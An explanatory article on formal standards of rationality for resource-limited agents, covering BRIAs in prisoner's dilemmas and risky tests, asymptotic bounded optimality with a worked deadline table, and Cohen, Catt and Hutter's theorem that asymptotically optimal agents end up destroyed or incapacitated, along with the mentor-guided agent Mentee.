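The criterion is even more lenient about total losses. An agent can estimate every day that it will receive a dollar, but take the empty box on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. This agent is a BRIA, because no hypothesis can promise more than a dollar and the average overestimate tends to zero, even though its total losses grow without limit. The logical induction criterion, by contrast, excludes a reasoner that keeps giving away dollars to a trader, however rarely.

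In games, BRIAs can behave differently from one another even in the long run. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each earn 60 cents if both cooperate and 20 cents if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns a dollar and the other earns nothing. A player can therefore guarantee at least 20 cents by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than 20 cents on average. They also prove that neither can average less than 20 cents in the long run. So two BRIAs may learn to cooperate, but the criterion doesn't require it.

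The proof shows how much freedom the agents have in choosing their tests. Both agents estimate a reward of 50 cents and cooperate on most days. On a small, unpredictable share of days, one of them tests every hypothesis that promises more than 50 cents while the other defects. The hypotheses earn at most 20 cents on those days, so the agent may keep rejecting them. Even a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 55 cents fails these tests, although it would have earned at least that much on most other days.

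An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because the two always make the same choice and earn more when they cooperate. But Oesterheld told Filan that in experiments with fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He was unsure whether cooperation would arise unless the two auctions were adjusted to be near copies of each other.

### Matching any rival on a faster machine

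*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed judging an agent's whole program by how well the agent does. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program for the same machine would do better in the agent's environment. This standard takes account of decision rationality, because a program that spends its time on the wrong questions will act later or less well than it could.

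Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with a weaker standard, which requires only that a program *eventually* return the choice that would have been right when it started. A chess program can meet that standard even if it takes $10^{50}$ times too long to choose a move. They also reject requiring a program to find the best sequence of computations for each decision, because that search itself takes time and is often harder than the decision.

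In simple cases, one can find a bounded-optimal program. One example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. Under certain assumptions about speed and accuracy, and at the arrival rate that is best for both, a well-chosen sequence of recognition programs does about 7% better than the best single program on the same hardware.

For more complicated agents the best program is hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. Let $V^*(l,M,n)$ be the worst result that program $l$ gets on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. The program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that

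$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n)\quad\text{for every rival program } l' \text{ and every } n>n_0,$$

where $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. In other words, a faster machine is all the program needs to match any rival on hard enough problems. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this is a uniform guarantee, since the same $k$ and $n_0$ apply to all rivals.

Ignoring constant factors is normal in computer science and makes general results possible. Russell and Subramanian do this to build a program for an agent that doesn't know how long it has to act. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in turn. Suppose the agent has three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. No rule fits into 1 second, the 2-second rule is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second rule is best for 8. The table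 compares this program, run on a machine four times faster, with a sequence of rules that is optimal on the original machine when the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 10 seconds.

| Seconds elapsed | Quality of answer, optimal sequence | Quality of answer, general program on the faster machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | none | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.75 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
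| 7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A factor of four is enough in general when each part is optimal for its own deadline. For any time $t$, one of the deadlines lies between $t$ and $2t$, and the deadlines up to and including that one total less than $4t$.

A logical inductor may waste any finite number of days, while an asymptotically bounded-optimal program may be slower by a constant factor, $k$. The slowdown is usually easier to fix, since people can buy a computer that is four times faster but can't wait $10^{100}$ days. But the definition doesn't limit $k$, so a program that idles for $10^{100}$ steps before each decision could qualify with a $k$ somewhat above $10^{100}$. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program "unless $k$ were enormous". The definition also lets a program fail at every problem of complexity up to $n_0$, which could be enormous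 too, although their average-case version has no such cut-off.

So this standard does not entirely avoid the objection about finite behaviour, but a proof that a program meets it may supply a value of $k$, as the proof here does, and anyone can then judge whether that value is tolerable. However, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design, whereas their auction works for any list of hypotheses that a program can write out.

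A standard could also avoid asymptotic limits. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws on Herbert Simon's idea that limited agents look for options that are good enough. It suggests that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had at the time. An agent that takes the empty box for $10^{100}$ days fails this test on the first day. But applying the test requires knowing which decisions are reasonable for a limited agent, which is what the other standards were meant to define.

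### Losses that end the game

The argument for the logical induction criterion treats any finite loss as acceptable as part of learning. This makes sense only if the reasoner can carry on afterwards. Someone who loses their last dollar can't make the next bet, and learning that a mushroom is poisonous doesn't help someone who dies from eating it.

LIA can test a new trader without taking such risks, because the trader's small budget barely moves the prices. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explains that an agent can't test advice about actions as safely. If you ignore a recommendation to exercise more, you never find out whether it was right. If a hypothesis recommends something disastrous, you can only test it by doing what it recommends.

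BRIAs have to run such tests. Suppose a safe option pays 50 cents a day, while pressing a button pays nothing and has a 1% chance of ending all future rewards. One hypothesis always recommends the button and promises a dollar. An agent that always takes the 50 cents is not a BRIA. If it estimates less than a dollar, it rejects a hypothesis it has never tested, and if it estimates a dollar every day, it overestimates by 50 cents. A BRIA must therefore keep pressing the button from time to time, and with probability 1 its rewards eventually end. After that, every option pays nothing, and an agent that learns to expect nothing meets the criterion.

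The agent can postpone most of its tests. If it presses the button only on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, it has a 36% chance of still receiving rewards after day $10^{100}$. This agent can be fairly safe for a very long time because the criterion sets no requirements for finite periods.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a similar result for agents that care about future rewards. Many theorems about learning by trial and error assume that an agent can get from any state of its environment to any other, and so recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and consider agents that can't rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a program can compute.

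Let $V^\pi(h_{<t})$ be the average future reward that agent $\pi$ can expect after the history $h_{<t}$, with distant rewards counting for less, and let $V^*(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any agent could achieve from there. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment,

$$V^*(h_{<t})-V^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The definition compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position, so an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no agent could do better from there.

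The theorem also depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent's real environment offers no way to approach maximal rewards forever. For any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either cause it or eventually lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself has lost much of its normal ability.

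The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything:

1. Suppose the agent keeps having the chance to press a button but presses it only five times.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth press, and then gives maximal rewards for ever.
3. The agent never presses a sixth time, so it would behave in the same way in that environment. There it would keep missing the maximal rewards, and by the No Heaven Assumption its own value would stay below them by some margin.
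4. So it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the definition.

The agent therefore presses the button infinitely often. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 presses is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is less than 1 in 20,000.

The theorem applies only to agents that take every computable environment seriously, and only when opportunities for disaster keep recurring, can be recognised by a program, and carry at least some fixed risk. Cohen and colleagues note that "incapacitated" is a strong word for some cases, such as a chess program that can't destroy itself. But the theorem does cover agents that researchers have proposed as ideals. For example, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proposes Inq, an agent that explores more often when it expects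 to learn more.

Counting all of an agent's losses from the start would not solve the problem. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which leads to a trap, and nothing indicates which. Whatever rule it follows, it has at least a 50% chance of walking into the trap in at least one version of the environment, so no learner can guarantee that it will do as well as someone who knew where the trap was.

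An agent in a dangerous environment shouldn't aim for asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that chooses each day between a sure reward of 0.5 and pressing a button, which pays 1 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never works and a 50% chance that it starts working on some unknown day and keeps working. The chance that it already works at the start is 25%. With future rewards discounted by 10% a day, pressing once and then sticking with the better option is worth 0.5875, so the agent should experiment. If a press on day 100 pays nothing, the probability that the button will ever work falls to 1/103. Another press is then worth less than 0.46, which is below the sure reward, so the agent never tries again.

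This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, because the button may start working on day 101 and the agent would never find out. Cohen and colleagues think an agent can reasonably decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. But this agent's caution depends on its starting probabilities, and a Bayesian that thought the button more promising would press it more often.

Cohen and colleagues' own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that in the limit Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and its chance of handing over control tends to zero. Matching a mentor is a more modest aim than doing as well as possible in every environment, and it doesn't force the agent to try everything. But a mentor may have avoided some complicated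 and dangerous course of action only because it was unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger. The performance guarantee also applies only in the limit, so we can't tell from it how well Mentee will do by any particular day.
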